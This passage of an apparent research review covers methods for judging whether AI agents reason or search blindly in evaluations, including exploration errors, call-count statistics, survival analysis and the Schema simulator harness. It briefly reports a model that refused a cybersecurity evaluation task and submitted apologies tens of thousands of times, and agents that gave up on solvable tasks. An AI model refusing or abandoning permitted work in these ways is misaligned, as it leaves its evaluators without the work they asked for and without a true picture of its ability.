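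- err = 1 if there are several targets, the move approaches one of them and S goes up; 0 if S doesn't go up

For example, an agent might start at the left end of a row of three cells it has already visited, with targets beyond both ends. It walks to the right-hand cell, comes back, and sets off to the right again. The first four moves use each connection twice, so S stays at 0. The fifth move uses the left-hand connection for a third time and enters the middle cell for a third time, which raises S to 2. The sixth raises it to 3. The method therefore allows one round trip and counts both moves of the second trip as errors.

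The exploration error rate is the number of errors in situations where the agent should or could explore, divided by the number of steps in those situations. The exploitation error rate is calculated the same way, and errors in the "either" situation count towards both.

Across 13 models, the logarithm of the exploration error rate accounted for 94.7% of the variation in success rates, and exploitation error accounted for 0.6%. Park and colleagues point out that the task's structure partly explains this, because an agent can't complete tasks it never finds. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both succeeded every time, but in the second half of their runs, Claude tended to head straight for known tasks, while Gemini chose routes that passed through new cells on the way.

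When the harness added a summary of visited cells, unvisited neighbours and ready tasks, GPT-4.1's success rate rose from 63.0% to 92.6%. Its exploration error rate fell from 0.297 to 0.053, and its successful runs shortened from 92.5 steps to 66.1. The agent could have worked out everything in the summary from its own history. Much of its apparent aimlessness therefore came from losing track of that information.

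The method has a serious gap as a test for brute force because it detects only disorganized search. Entering a new cell always counts as progress, so an agent that sweeps the whole map row by row makes no exploration errors. Park and colleagues also warn that the error rates depend on the path each agent takes, which makes them better for describing behaviour than for ranking models.

### Wide search by people, ignored answers by agents

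Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries*, found that trying many different things is closer to a sign of purposeful exploration than of blind search. Their benchmark, AutumnBench, has 43 small grid worlds with hidden rules. A player explores a world freely for as long as it likes and then takes a test, such as predicting a hidden part of the screen or noticing that a rule has changed.

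The comparison covered 517 people and five models from 2025. In one world, people clicked on an average of 75.7 different cells and the models on 7.0 to 23.3. The paper's text says that people tried more distinct clicks in every environment, but its own table has them highest in only 29 of the 43. Still, people generally searched more widely and understood far more. An aggregate of good human performances, the 80th percentile on each problem, scored 90.2%, and the best of the five models scored 27.5%. (Claude Opus 4.6, which the researchers tested later, reached 39.9%.)

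People's exploration also triggered more of the hidden rules, 92.5% on average against 69% to 83% for the models. An agent can fail because it tries too few options, and *Failing to Explore* (2026) likewise reports that language models explore too little and commit too early.

After resetting a world, people also tended to replay much of what they had just done. Warrier and colleagues measured this by the longest sequence of actions that appears in the same order before and after the reset, as a share of the stretch compared. If a player does up, up, click A, wait and then, after a reset, up, up, click B, wait, the ratio is 3/4. People averaged 0.64, and the models averaged between 0.19 and 0.36. Experimenters isolate a cause by repeating a sequence with one change, but a simple repeat counter would flag most of that repetition as looping.

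The difference may be smaller than it looks. The human interface recorded a "wait" whenever the player paused briefly, and long strings of waits match each other easily. People's and models' runs also differed in length by about a factor of ten, which affects how many distinct clicks each could make.

A log can look purposeful even though the agent is ignoring important evidence. Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, planted the complete solution to each task in the agent's environment, usually as a file called `solution.sh` in the working folder. In AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday digital tasks, it was a command whose description said that it returned the solution. These are the ranges across three models:

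| Benchmark | Runs in which the agent saw the solution | Runs in which it opened, ran or requested it |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | 79–81% | 37–50% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 53–98% | 6–17% |
| AppWorld | Over 90% | Under 7% |

The researchers had another model read the agent's reasoning each time the agent saw the solution but didn't use it, to check whether it had suspected a trap. The second model found no such suspicion in any run. Most often the agent didn't mention the solution. On Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b used 18% of the solutions it found when its reasoning effort was set to low and 46% when it was set to high. A message asking it to reflect on what it had just seen raised the share of all runs in which it used the solution from 37% to 53%.

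An agent that ignores the file and works steadily through its own plan may show none of the five signs. But ignoring the file isn't always a failure of reasoning. Many developers would want an agent to do the work itself instead of copying an answer it came across, and an agent may ignore the file for that reason without saying so in its written reasoning. The models in the study were also much less capable than today's best.

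### A diagnostic procedure

An evaluator who suspects brute force can proceed as follows:

1. Before looking at any results, define the five signs for the task and decide what values would count as suspicious.
2. Record every environment action with its inputs, its result, the state before and after it, and its position in the series of tasks. Remove timestamps and other details that would make identical results look different.
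3. Run a random agent at least ten times under the same rules and budget. *CogArena* (2026) did this for each of its tasks, and replaced, tightened or dropped several behavioural measures that random key presses had passed too easily.
4. Run a second control that is blind but tidy, trying each option once in listed order. Random agents repeat themselves so much that almost any program with a memory looks intelligent beside them. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025) adds systematic search to a random agent one component at a time, which shows how much each contributes without any language model.
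5. Compute the five signs for the agent and both controls. Keep the first encounter with a set of rules separate from later tasks, because exhaustive search is often reasonable at first.
6. Mark the points at which the evidence favoured a particular next action, and count how often the agent took it. Compare this with chance, as in the test of cycle tracing.
7. Withhold or delay the feedback, as Yin and colleagues did, and see whether the agent chooses any worse.
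8. Read a random sample of logs by hand, including successes and failures, without knowing which model produced them. If a model has classified the rest, check its labels too.

Controls such as a random agent can greatly change the interpretation of a result. In AutumnBench's planning tasks, a random agent with 1,000 steps reached the goal 39.9% of the time, while the five original models scored between 14.0% and 34.9%. The random agent always succeeded in nine of the 43 worlds. The models may have taken far fewer steps, but success on these tasks is still weak evidence of understanding.

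Sample size matters in steps 6 and 8. If chance is 11%, a random agent will usually take the favoured action about 5 to 17 times in 100 opportunities, so an agent that does so 14 times could easily be guessing. Engländer and colleagues checked 50 of their judge's classifications by hand and found the evidence correct in all of them, but with 50 checks the true error rate could still be as high as 6%.

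The verdict can be wrong in both directions. A reasoning agent can appear to search blindly for any of the ordinary reasons for a high action count, such as careful checking or a harness that doesn't retain earlier results. It can also appear to do so if it repeats actions as part of a controlled experiment or, in step 6, if it uses a good strategy that the evaluator didn't think of. An agent that relies on brute force will look purposeful if it tries the options in a neat order, already knows the answer from training, or searches somewhere the log doesn't cover. When the signs disagree, the feedback test in step 7 deserves the most weight, because in that test the evaluator changes the evidence and observes the effect, while the other measures only describe a pattern.

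## Comparing agents of different ability

If reasoning saves actions, a more capable agent should need fewer of them. Some experiments fit this pattern and others contradict it, partly because more capable agents tend to guess less but look things up and check more often. The rest of the disagreement is an artifact of averaging over successful runs, which can make the better agent appear less efficient.

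### Capable agents that made fewer calls

*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Agentic Reasoning*, a 2025 study, trained small models to solve problems using a code tool. Agents that thought longer and called tools less often did better. The strongest agents used few calls even though the reward added 0.1 points per call, up to a limit, to the 1 point for a correct answer. But the agents also differed in starting model and training method, so the study doesn't show that a weak agent would improve by making fewer calls.

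The model that made the fewest calls had already been trained to reason at length. It scored well from the start but hardly used the code tool, and its calls gradually fell to zero during further training. It was working the problems out in its text, where trial and error is not counted.

Better agents also seem to submit fewer guesses. The UK AI Security Institute's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* summarizes a study of 6,390 attempts at cybersecurity tasks, in which an agent has to find a hidden string called a flag. Nine models, released between February 2024 and May 2025, made ten attempts at each of 71 tasks and could submit as many flags as they liked. In its full case study, the institute reports that newer models solved more tasks but tended to submit fewer flags. As with the proofs in Lean, submissions are a better sign of guessing than total calls.

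### Capable agents that made more calls

In GSM-Agent, where an agent searches a database for the facts missing from a school arithmetic problem, the more accurate models generally searched more. These are eight of the 12 models that Zhu and colleagues tested:

| Model | Accuracy | Calls per task | Tasks in which it found every document |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 68.5% | 13.3 | 53% |
| GPT-5 | 66.8% | 10.0 | 52% |
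| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56.0% | 7.4 | 42% |
| Grok 4 | 53.0% | 7.2 | 42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38.3% | 2.9 | 25% |
| Kimi K2 | 37.4% | 5.4 | 24% |
| GPT-4o | 22.7% | 1.9 | 22% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 19.4% | 0.9 | 8% |

Across all 12 models, the rank correlation between accuracy and number of calls is 0.87. The arithmetic is easy, so an agent that fails usually hasn't found the facts.

Weak agents don't match strong ones just by searching longer. When Zhu and colleagues prompted three of the weaker models to continue whenever they tried to stop, accuracy rose only marginally. GPT-5's accuracy rose much more steeply with the number of calls, so its searches must have been better as well as more numerous.

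The researchers sorted the documents into 250 topics and matched each search to the nearest one. Accuracy correlated strongly with the share of searches that returned to a topic the agent had left, and only weakly with the share that opened a new topic. Part of the correlation with returns arises because returning to a topic takes at least three calls, and several weak models averaged two or fewer. But when the researchers used prompts and extra tools to change how four models searched, the changes that increased returns also tended to increase accuracy. As in AutumnBench, simply counting repeats would penalize the better agents.

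Hariharan, Girit and colleagues (2025), in *Breakpoint*, found a similar pattern in code repair. They damaged functions in real software projects and, by default, gave each agent 16 tool calls and four attempts at a repair. The more successful models generally gathered more information before submitting anything, and o4-mini gathered the most, but Claude 3.7 did about as well with fewer calls.

In scientific work, the extra actions are often checks. *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of real requests from scientists, counted the verification actions of nine models. Claude Opus 5 made 23.9 per run, and the small model Gemma 4 31B made 0.58. Ranking the models by these counts gave nearly the same order as ranking them by score. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara et al., 2026) likewise found that stronger models formed more hypotheses and gathered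 more evidence per run. But in 68% of the runs analysed, the agent ignored a result it had obtained, and the structure of the reasoning was similar in strong and weak models. So even when agents that gather more evidence get better results, this doesn't show that they reason from the evidence.

Sometimes an agent's action count has no clear relation to its ability. *SCARVA* (2026) tested agents that assess software by reading its source code, inspecting its history and running tests. Qwen 3.8 averaged 125.1 calls per assessment and Claude Sonnet 5.5 averaged 17.6, yet both were highly accurate. The test was small, since Qwen made 1,501 calls in total, or enough for about 12 assessments.

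### Persistence against precision

Fuchs, Katz and Goldberg (2026), in *You Know What I Mean*, tested whether agents can find what a user is referring to. An agent reads a chat between software developers in which someone mentions, say, a fix from the day before. It then has to find the exact item on GitHub, a site where developers share code, with 22 search tools and a budget of ten calls. These are five of the nine agents:

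| Agent | Success | Calls per example | Excess calls per solved example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 67.00% | 10.51 | 6.27 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 63.25% | 3.85 | 0.25 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 60.25% | 8.00 | 2.08 |
| Grok 4.1 | 54.00% | 9.56 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5-mini | 49.00% | 6.39 | 2.03 |

The excess is the number of calls in a correct run minus the fewest calls any agent used to solve the same example. Fuchs and colleagues calculated it only for examples that at least two agents solved. Using the lowest count as the baseline requires no theory about the task, but that count may be partly due to luck.

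Gemini 3 Flash was the most accurate and made by far the most calls. On 280 of the 400 examples, its success rate rose from 23% with a budget of one call to 64% with six and 74% with 16. Opus 4.7 came across the right item in 72.0% of examples, compared with 75.0% for Flash by its tenth call, but made little more than a third as many calls on average.

This doesn't establish which agent is better. The gap in success is 3.75 percentage points, with a standard error of about 3.4 assuming the two results are independent, so it could easily be due to chance. Opus also ran in a different harness, Claude Code. The two columns may not count the same things, because Flash's average total exceeds the budget of ten and Grok's high average total is hard to reconcile with its tiny excess.

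### Low counts from giving up

An agent can also keep its count low by stopping too early, as GPT-OSS-120B did in ZebraArena. In GSM-Agent, DeepSeek-V3 averaged less than one search per problem and found every necessary document in only 8% of tasks. It still had a perfect score on the measure of waste that counts calls made after all the necessary documents are found, because it made none.

*DeployBench* (2026), which asks agents to get research software running, records how each run ended. A separate program checks whether the software works. Each model made 51 runs:

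| Model | Runs the agent ended | Successes among them | Runs a limit ended | Successes among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 25 | 20 | 26 | 4 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 31 | 19 | 20 | 7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 28 | 13 | 23 | 1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 32 | 4 | 19 | 2 |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 45 | 3 | 6 | 1 |

GPT-5.4-Mini nearly always stopped by itself, and 42 of those 45 runs failed. It is unclear from these numbers whether it gave up or mistook the task for finished, but either way a short run would not be a sign of efficiency. GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes kept working until time ran out, even though the software already worked.

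Whether giving up lowers the count depends on the harness. In the cyber tests, several agents gave up on difficult tasks, and in about 30% of their messages they said the task could not be solved with the information provided. Whenever a model replied without calling a tool, the harness prompted it to continue, until it found the flag or ran out of tokens or room for text. An agent that had given up therefore produced a long transcript with few tool calls, and most transcripts of fewer than 100 messages were successes. If the harness had let the same agents quit, many of the short transcripts would probably have been failures.

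Some models resigned far more often than others, and the newest model from each of the two developers hardly resigned at all. One model refused to take part but still called the submission tool 60,000 times in 710 attempts, about 85 times per attempt, mostly to enter some version of an apology for not complying. A count of submissions alone would make this model appear to have guessed more persistently than any other in the study.

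An agent can also stop exploring before its run ends. In *Failing to Explore*, every agent had a fixed number of queries, so an agent could not shorten its run by giving up. One task was to find the highest point of a hidden curve with a narrow main peak and several lower ones. GPT-5, at its lowest reasoning effort, reached 72% of the maximum on average with 48 queries. A program a few lines long reached 97% by spreading most of its queries across the whole range and then searching near the best point.

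On another task, the agent searched a tree for the node with the highest reward, and some branches looked promising at first but didn't lead to high rewards. GPT-5 reached 63% of the maximum with 48 queries in one run. When the researchers divided the 48 queries among four separate runs and took the best result, it reached 94%. A single run could have made the same queries, but the model tended to settle on a branch too early.

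### The selection problem

Suppose agents A and B attempt ten easy tasks and ten hard ones, with a limit of 50 calls per task. A solves each easy task in 5 calls but uses all 50 on each hard task and fails. B solves each easy task in 4 calls and each hard task in 40.

Many evaluations report the average number of calls on the tasks an agent solved. For A, this is 5. For B, it is

(10 × 4 + 10 × 40) / 20 = 22.

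B appears to be more than four times as wasteful as A, yet it does better on every task. B's average is higher because it includes tasks that A failed to solve. A's average would also rise, from 5 calls to 8.6, if A learned to solve one hard task in 45 calls.

A similar reversal appears in real data. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) analysed 9,374 runs in which 19 coding agents tried to fix 500 bugs. For every agent, failed runs were longer than successful ones, by between 14% and 112%. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025) earlier found differences of 12.6% to 82.5% for three agents. Task difficulty could explain this link between length and failure, because all the agents in the larger study took more steps on harder tasks, which they are also more likely to fail.

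Mehtiyev and Assunção then compared agents on the same task, using the 416 tasks that some agents solved and others failed. The successful agents took an average of 44.0 steps and the unsuccessful ones 39.6. The successful agents took more steps on 263 of the 416 tasks, or 63%.

Comparing runs on the same task removes differences in difficulty but introduces differences between agents. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* reports that the coding harness SWE-agent usually takes two to three times as many steps as OpenHands, another harness. If the agents that take more steps happen to use better models, successful runs will be longer even if the extra steps achieve nothing. Holding both the agent and the task fixed means comparing an agent's successes with its own failures on the same task. That requires repeated runs, and Mehtiyev and Assunção had only one run per agent and task.

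How the agents used their steps was more informative than how many they took. On one bug, two agents in the same harness took 37 and 36 steps. The agent with Claude 4 Sonnet read the code, reproduced the bug, made one edit and checked it several times. The agent with GPT-4 edited the code repeatedly, introduced 28 syntax errors and never ran the project's tests. Across the 19 agents, those that waited longer before their first edit tended to solve more tasks (a correlation of 0.68), as did those that spent a larger share of their steps on testing (0.50).

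### Fairer ways to compare A and B

Each of these methods gives a different picture of the two invented agents:

| Method | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Average calls on the tasks each agent solved | 5 | 22 |
| Average calls on the tasks both solved | 5 | 4 |
| Average calls on all tasks, up to the limit of 50 | 27.5 | 22 |
| Tasks solved within 4 calls | 0 | 10 |
| Tasks solved within 5 calls | 10 | 10 |
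| Tasks solved within 40 calls | 10 | 20 |
| Average ratio to A's calls on the tasks both solved | 1 | 0.8 |

The simplest remedy is to compare the agents only on tasks that both solved, which puts B ahead. However, this leaves out the ten hard tasks, where B's advantage is largest, so the success rates have to be reported alongside it. The set of shared tasks also shrinks as more agents are compared. Only 29 of the 500 tasks were solved by all 19 of Mehtiyev and Assunção's agents, and those were presumably among the easiest.

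Reporting results by difficulty shows how each agent performs on the hard tasks. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) gives accuracy and total calls separately for easy, medium and hard tasks. For A and B, this would show that A made 5 calls and B made 4 on the easy tasks, while on the hard tasks A made 50 calls with no successes and B made 40 calls with ten successes. The evaluator should assign the difficulty levels before the runs, since levels based on the results could favour one agent.

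#### Runs stopped by a limit

When a call limit ends a run, the evaluator knows only that the agent would have needed more calls than the limit allowed. Statisticians call such an observation right-censored. Leaving these runs out brings back the selection problem, and recording them as if the agent had finished at call 50 understates how many calls it needed.

A step limit can stop many more runs on one side of a comparison than on the other. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) compared coding agents with and without an extra tool, and 1,454 runs reached the step limit without the tool, compared with 285 with it. Agents may also have different limits. *Understanding Software Engineering Agents* (2025) notes that RepairAgent stops after 40 rounds, while OpenHands allows up to 100. The evaluator can compare such agents fairly only up to the lower limit.

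Medical researchers have the same problem when a study ends before every patient has recovered or died, and they use survival analysis to handle it. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) applies the method to agents. It records the step at which each agent first takes an action that ends its run, and treats an agent that never does so as censored at step 20. For a comparison of efficiency, the event would be solving the task. The Kaplan–Meier estimate of the share of tasks still unsolved after t calls is

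S(t) = product over i ≤ t of (1 − d_i / n_i),

where n_i is the number of runs still going just before call i and d_i is the number that succeed at that call.

A's curve falls from 1 to 0.5 at call 5 and stays there. B's falls to 0.5 at call 4 and to 0 at call 40. The area under the curve up to the limit, called the restricted mean, is the average number of calls spent before success, counting no more than 50 per task:

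- A: 5 × 1 + 45 × 0.5 = 27.5
- B: 4 × 1 + 36 × 0.5 = 22

This reverses the original order without discarding any task. The result depends on the limit, so the evaluator must report it. With a limit of 30 calls, B would not finish the hard tasks either, and the averages would be 17.5 and 17.

An agent that gives up needs different treatment. Suppose A abandons each hard task after 3 calls. Its average over all 20 runs is now 4, which makes it look much more efficient than B. Treating the abandoned runs as censored doesn't correct this. Ten runs drop out at call 3 and the other ten succeed at call 5, so the estimate of unsolved tasks falls to 0, as if A would have solved all 20 tasks in 5 calls each.

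The error arises because the Kaplan–Meier method assumes that runs that drop out would have done as well as those that continue, but an agent usually gives up because the task is going badly. It is safer to count an abandoned task as unsolved up to the limit, which gives A the same 27.5 as before. The evaluator should report in a separate column how often each agent gave up.

#### Tasks solved as calls accumulate

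Plotting tasks solved against calls allowed per task avoids reducing each agent's performance to one number. B has solved ten tasks by call 4, and A has solved ten by call 5. Both curves then stay level until call 40, when B's rises to 20. B's curve is never below A's, so B is at least as good at any call limit. Real curves often cross, and then which agent is better depends on how many calls the user can allow.

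Hariharan and colleagues drew such a curve from finished runs by calculating the share of tasks the agent would have solved if it had stopped after its first, second or later repair attempt. When the function to fix was known, the second attempt improved every model's results and later attempts added little. Fuchs and colleagues instead ran Gemini 3 Flash separately at each budget. The two methods can give different curves because an agent with a known limit of six calls may use them differently from one with a limit of 16.

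#### Ratios for each task

The ratio in the table is 0.8 because B needs 4 calls wherever A needs 5. Ratios matter more when the shared tasks differ in length. Suppose A also solves one of the hard tasks, in 30 calls against B's 40. Each agent has now used 80 calls on the 11 shared tasks, so their averages are equal even though B used fewer calls on ten of them.

Taking the ratio for each task first gives every task the same weight. The evaluator should use the geometric mean, which for n tasks is

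exp( (1/n) · Σ ln(B's calls / A's calls) ).

The geometric mean of ten ratios of 0.8 and one of 1.33 is 0.84, so B typically needs about 16% fewer calls than A. An ordinary average of ratios is unreliable because it depends on which agent is the reference. If A needs 10 calls and B needs 20 on one task, and the counts are reversed on the next, the ordinary average makes each agent appear to need 25% more calls when the other is the reference. The geometric mean is 1, meaning the agents are equal. Total calls are still the right measure for someone who pays per call.

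#### Repeated runs and intervals

A difference of one call may be noise. *Knowing When to Stop* tests such differences with a sign-flip test. The test adds up the paired differences within each task and calculates how often a result at least as extreme would occur if each task's difference were equally likely to be positive or negative. B used fewer calls than A on all ten easy tasks. If the two agents were equal, all ten differences would have the same sign with probability 2 / 2^10, or about 0.002.

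The unit of analysis in this test must be the task. Five runs of each of ten tasks are not 50 independent observations, because B will have an advantage in all five runs of a task that happens to suit it.

Real counts also vary from run to run, unlike those of A and B. Suppose each agent's count on a given easy task has a standard deviation of 2 calls. With one run per task, the 95% interval for the difference between the agents is 1 ± 1.75 calls, which includes zero. With ten runs per task, it narrows to 1 ± 0.55.

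*LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* runs each experiment three times and reports the mean and standard deviation. Three runs are much better than one, but they give only a rough estimate of the variation. If the counts are roughly normally distributed, the true standard deviation could be from half to six times the estimate. More runs make the result more precise only for the tasks tested. To learn whether B would be more economical on other tasks, the evaluator needs to test more tasks.

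## Checking for computation and memory that the count misses

Two agents that take the same small number of actions may have used very different amounts of computation to choose them. One may also remember more than the other, or have seen the task before. An action count includes none of this, so an evaluator has to measure it separately.

### Search inside a simulator

An agent that has written a game's rules as a program can try out moves in the program instead of in the game. With four possible moves at each turn, there are 4^12, or about 16.8 million, sequences of twelve moves. The agent could try them all in the program and then play a winning one in the game, and its action count would be twelve.

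Building up those sequences one move at a time takes 4 + 4² + … + 4^12 ≈ 22.4 million simulated moves. At 1,000 moves per second, the minimum speed that ARC Prize set for its game engine, this would take just over six hours. But many sequences lead to the same position. If the only thing that changes is where a piece stands on a board of 400 squares, the program has at most 400 × 4 = 1,600 moves to check, however long the plan. Breadth-first search examines the positions one move away, then those two moves away, and so on, skipping any position it has already seen.

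*Schema*, published in September 2026, prints the output of one such search in the ARC-AGI-3 game ls20. The search found a 15-step plan after expanding 2,496 nodes and reaching 795 distinct states. The number of nodes is far smaller than the billion or so possible sequences of 15 moves, but it amounts to about 166 for every action ARC-AGI-3 counts.

The benchmark's rules allow this because they count only moves in the game. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* notes that such a rule strongly favours planning in code over trial and error in the game.

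Capable agents build simulators on their own initiative. ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra in PRO-LONG, a harness that lets the model execute code and search a full record of its history. Astra wrote its own models of the games and search programs. In tu93, a maze with guards, it started with a maze solver, then added programs to handle combat and moving patrols, and another to compare its predictions with what happened.

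Removing the tools from the harness doesn't fully rule out such search. *ARC-AGI-3* acknowledges that a model could be using its own tools behind its developer's interface, where the evaluator can't see them.

### How Schema works

Schema is a harness built around this kind of search. The model decides when to use each of four operations:

1. Write the rules as a program. The program describes the objects on the screen and predicts what each action will do to them.
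2. Check the program against history. The harness replays every recorded action through the program and lists the predictions that were wrong.
3. Search inside the program. The model specifies a target, such as finishing the level or reaching a position that would test an uncertain rule. The harness then looks for a sequence of actions that leads there.
4. Act, and stop at the first mismatch. The harness carries out the plan one action at a time and compares each result with the prediction. If they differ, it drops the rest of the plan and returns the result to the model.

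In symbols, the program P computes

(ô_{t+1}, z_{t+1}) = P(z_t, o_t, a_t),

where o_t is the current screen, a_t the action, z_t whatever the program remembers from earlier, and ô_{t+1} the predicted next screen. The program passes the check when ô_{i+1} agrees with the observed o_{i+1} for every past action i.

On level 3 of ls20, the agent's program predicted that a key would stay orange, but it turned blue. In the check, the program predicted 138 of 139 past transitions correctly. After the model added a rule for the tile that changes the key's colour, the program predicted all 139 correctly. The 15-step plan comes from the same level.

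The researchers compared Schema with each model's usual coding harness, Claude Code or Codex, on the 25 public games:

| Model | RHAE in its coding harness | RHAE in Schema | Games won in Schema |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 58.7% | 99.2% | 25 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum effort | 62.3% | 96.7% | 25 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra-high effort | 57.4% | 91.8% | 24 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 45.4% | 86.1% | 22 |

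With Fable 5, Schema completed all 183 levels in 9,835 actions, 57% of the human baseline's 17,135. It beat the baseline on 163 levels.

Part of Fable 5's 40-point gain comes from finishing more games, since it won only 14 in Claude Code. Agents in the coding harnesses can also write and run programs, so access to code alone doesn't explain the gain. Schema adds a routine for checking a program, searching it and detecting when it is wrong. This routine mattered more than the choice of model. Opus 4.8 in Schema scored far higher than Fable 5 in Claude Code, although Fable 5 scored higher when both ran in the same harness.

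These scores are not comparable with the official ones because the official games are harder, and only ARC Prize and a few partners can study them while designing a harness.

### Removing one part at a time

To see what each part contributes, the researchers removed them one by one. They used Opus 4.8 on the ten public games that take people the most actions:

| Version | RHAE |
|---|---|
| Full Schema | 72.9% |
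| Rules written in prose instead of a program | 58.8% |
| No check against history | 62.3% |
| No search | 59.2% |
| No check while acting | 52.4% |

The effect of search is easiest to see on level 5 of ls20, where the agent carries a symbol and has to meet a moving marker at the right moment to rotate the symbol before the agent's energy runs out. Without search, the agent entered the level with a program that matched all 252 recorded transitions, but the model had to work out its routes itself. It took 233 actions, compared with 65 when it had search.

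The same model produced both counts, and even in the longer run it had a program that explained everything it had seen, so most of the 168-action difference probably comes from the search procedure. However, this is a single level, and it may have contained something that the earlier transitions didn't cover.

Removing the check that runs while the agent acts did the most damage. On level 2 of ls20, the agent committed to a 43-action plan that relied on using a refuelling station twice. The first action showed that a station disappears after use, but the harness carried out the other 42 and the agent ran out of energy. Across the ten games, 58% of this version's actions came after a plan had gone wrong. The harness was carrying out the rest of the plan before the model could respond, but in a log this looks like an agent persisting with a refuted assumption, one of the five signs of blind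 search.

The check against history protects what the agent has already learned. In ar25, a game about mirror images, the version without this check changed its program to fix a problem on level 3. That change reduced its correct predictions for level 1 from 16 out of 16 to 1 out of 16.

The scores are too noisy to rank the four parts. In the main evaluation, Schema with Opus 4.8 averaged 84.8% on the same ten games, almost 12 points more than the full version scored in the ablation. The ablation limited each game to 2,000 actions, but this doesn't easily explain the gap, because in the main evaluation the agent had needed fewer than 1,000 actions in each of these games to complete the levels it solved. Removing the check against history lowered the score by 10.6 points, less than the difference between the two runs of the full system. All four parts probably still help, since the full version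 did better than every reduced one in both runs.

### Reasoning, brute force or both

Schema's route-finding is often brute force. In one level of cn04, where pieces have to fit together at their connectors, the agent's program tried rotations and positions until it found an arrangement that worked. The agent finished the level in 279 actions, while the version that kept its rules in prose took 1,219.

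Finding the rules is a different matter. The researchers also tested Schema on DiG-bench, a set of text games with hidden rules. In one of them, the agent submits strings of the letters a to d, learns whether each satisfies the rule, and then takes a quiz. GPT-6 Astra's queries on the third level went like this:

| Current hypothesis | Queries | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| None | a: yes | Guess that the string must end in a |
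| Ends in a | b, c, d, ab, ba: no | ba contradicts the guess |
| Starts and ends in a | aa, aba, ac: yes | ac contradicts the guess |
| More a's than b's | baa: yes; abba: no; cad: yes | All three fit |

The agent inferred from feedback, changing its hypothesis each time an answer contradicted it. It used twelve queries and then answered all eight quiz questions correctly.

An agent can still use brute force at this stage, because it can rewrite its program and recheck it as often as it likes without adding to the action count. It could generate thousands of candidate rules and keep any that fit. A rule that answers yes or no at random has a 1 in 4,096 chance of matching twelve answers, so an agent that tried 10,000 such rules would find, on average, two or three that fit by luck.

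A rule found this way would usually fail on new cases, and would have only a 1 in 256 chance of getting all eight quiz questions right. Correct predictions of new results are therefore much better evidence of understanding than a program that fits old results. An evaluator can compute the accuracy of these predictions from Schema's logs.

Whether the search should count against the agent depends on the purpose of the count. If each action is expensive or risky, as in a laboratory or a live customer database, a user should want the agent to make its mistakes in a simulator. If the count is meant to measure the model's own reasoning, part of the credit belongs to the search program. The search also affects the comparison with people, because the 57% figure compares a model that had a planner with ARC Prize's testers, who had no code interpreter or scratch pad.

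### When more thinking costs less

An agent can also replace actions with thought. ARC Prize's results for GPT-6 Astra mostly show that this makes each run less expensive. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep, while the Provider Adapter uses the developer's own system to preserve the model's reasoning and condense long conversations.

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Adapter |
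|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |

In the Standard harness, Astra scored 27.5 points more at maximum effort than with no reasoning effort, for about half the cost.

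The likely explanation is that every action requires another request to the model, which has to read the game's history again. If a run takes N actions, and each costs c for reading and r for thinking, the total is

cost = N × (c + r).

Suppose reading the history costs 10 cents per action. An agent that spends 1 cent per action on thinking and takes 300 actions costs $33. An agent that spends 12 cents per action on thinking and takes 100 actions costs $22. At these prices, the extra thinking saves money if it cuts the number of actions by more than half. The history gets longer during a run, so later actions tend to cost more.

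The Adapter results support this explanation. All six scores are within 3.2 points of each other, so Astra completed almost everything at every setting, yet the cost fell steadily as effort rose. ARC Prize doesn't give the number of actions at each setting, which would test the explanation directly.

In the Standard harness, an agent that gets stuck early plays fewer levels because of the five-times cutoff, so it costs less. This may be why low effort cost less than both medium and none, despite having the worst score in the table. The cost per percentage point of score was $416 at maximum effort, $1,415 at none and $2,181 at low.

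It is unclear whether the pattern appears in later models. ARC Prize's results table runs to late November 2026, but it lists only one ARC-AGI-3 score per model and no costs. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* plots score against cost and connects each model's points across reasoning levels. A line showing higher scores at lower cost would be another case.

There is no reason to expect the pattern everywhere. In coding, higher effort also makes Claude check more of its work, so it can both think more and take more actions.

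A run that uses few actions can also be expensive. With the Adapter and maximum effort, Astra used about half as many actions as the human baseline, but the run cost about $315 for each of the 55 games. ARC Prize paid its testers about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

### What the harness lets a model remember

Astra's best score rose from 62.7% in the Standard harness to 99.9% with the Adapter. These two figures come from different effort settings, but the gain is large at every setting. At high effort, for example, the score rose from 54.8% to 99.9%.

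The Adapter preserves Astra's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations instead of leaving the model to rely on its notes. The row for no reasoning effort suggests that condensing matters a great deal, because the score rose from 35.2% to 96.7% even though there should be little or no hidden reasoning to preserve at that setting.

OpenAI had reported a similar effect in July for GPT-5.6 Sol. On the public games, two settings raised its score from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut its output tokens to about a sixth. OpenAI had an interest in showing that the harness caused the low score, but ARC Prize later measured an even larger gain in its own tests on Astra.

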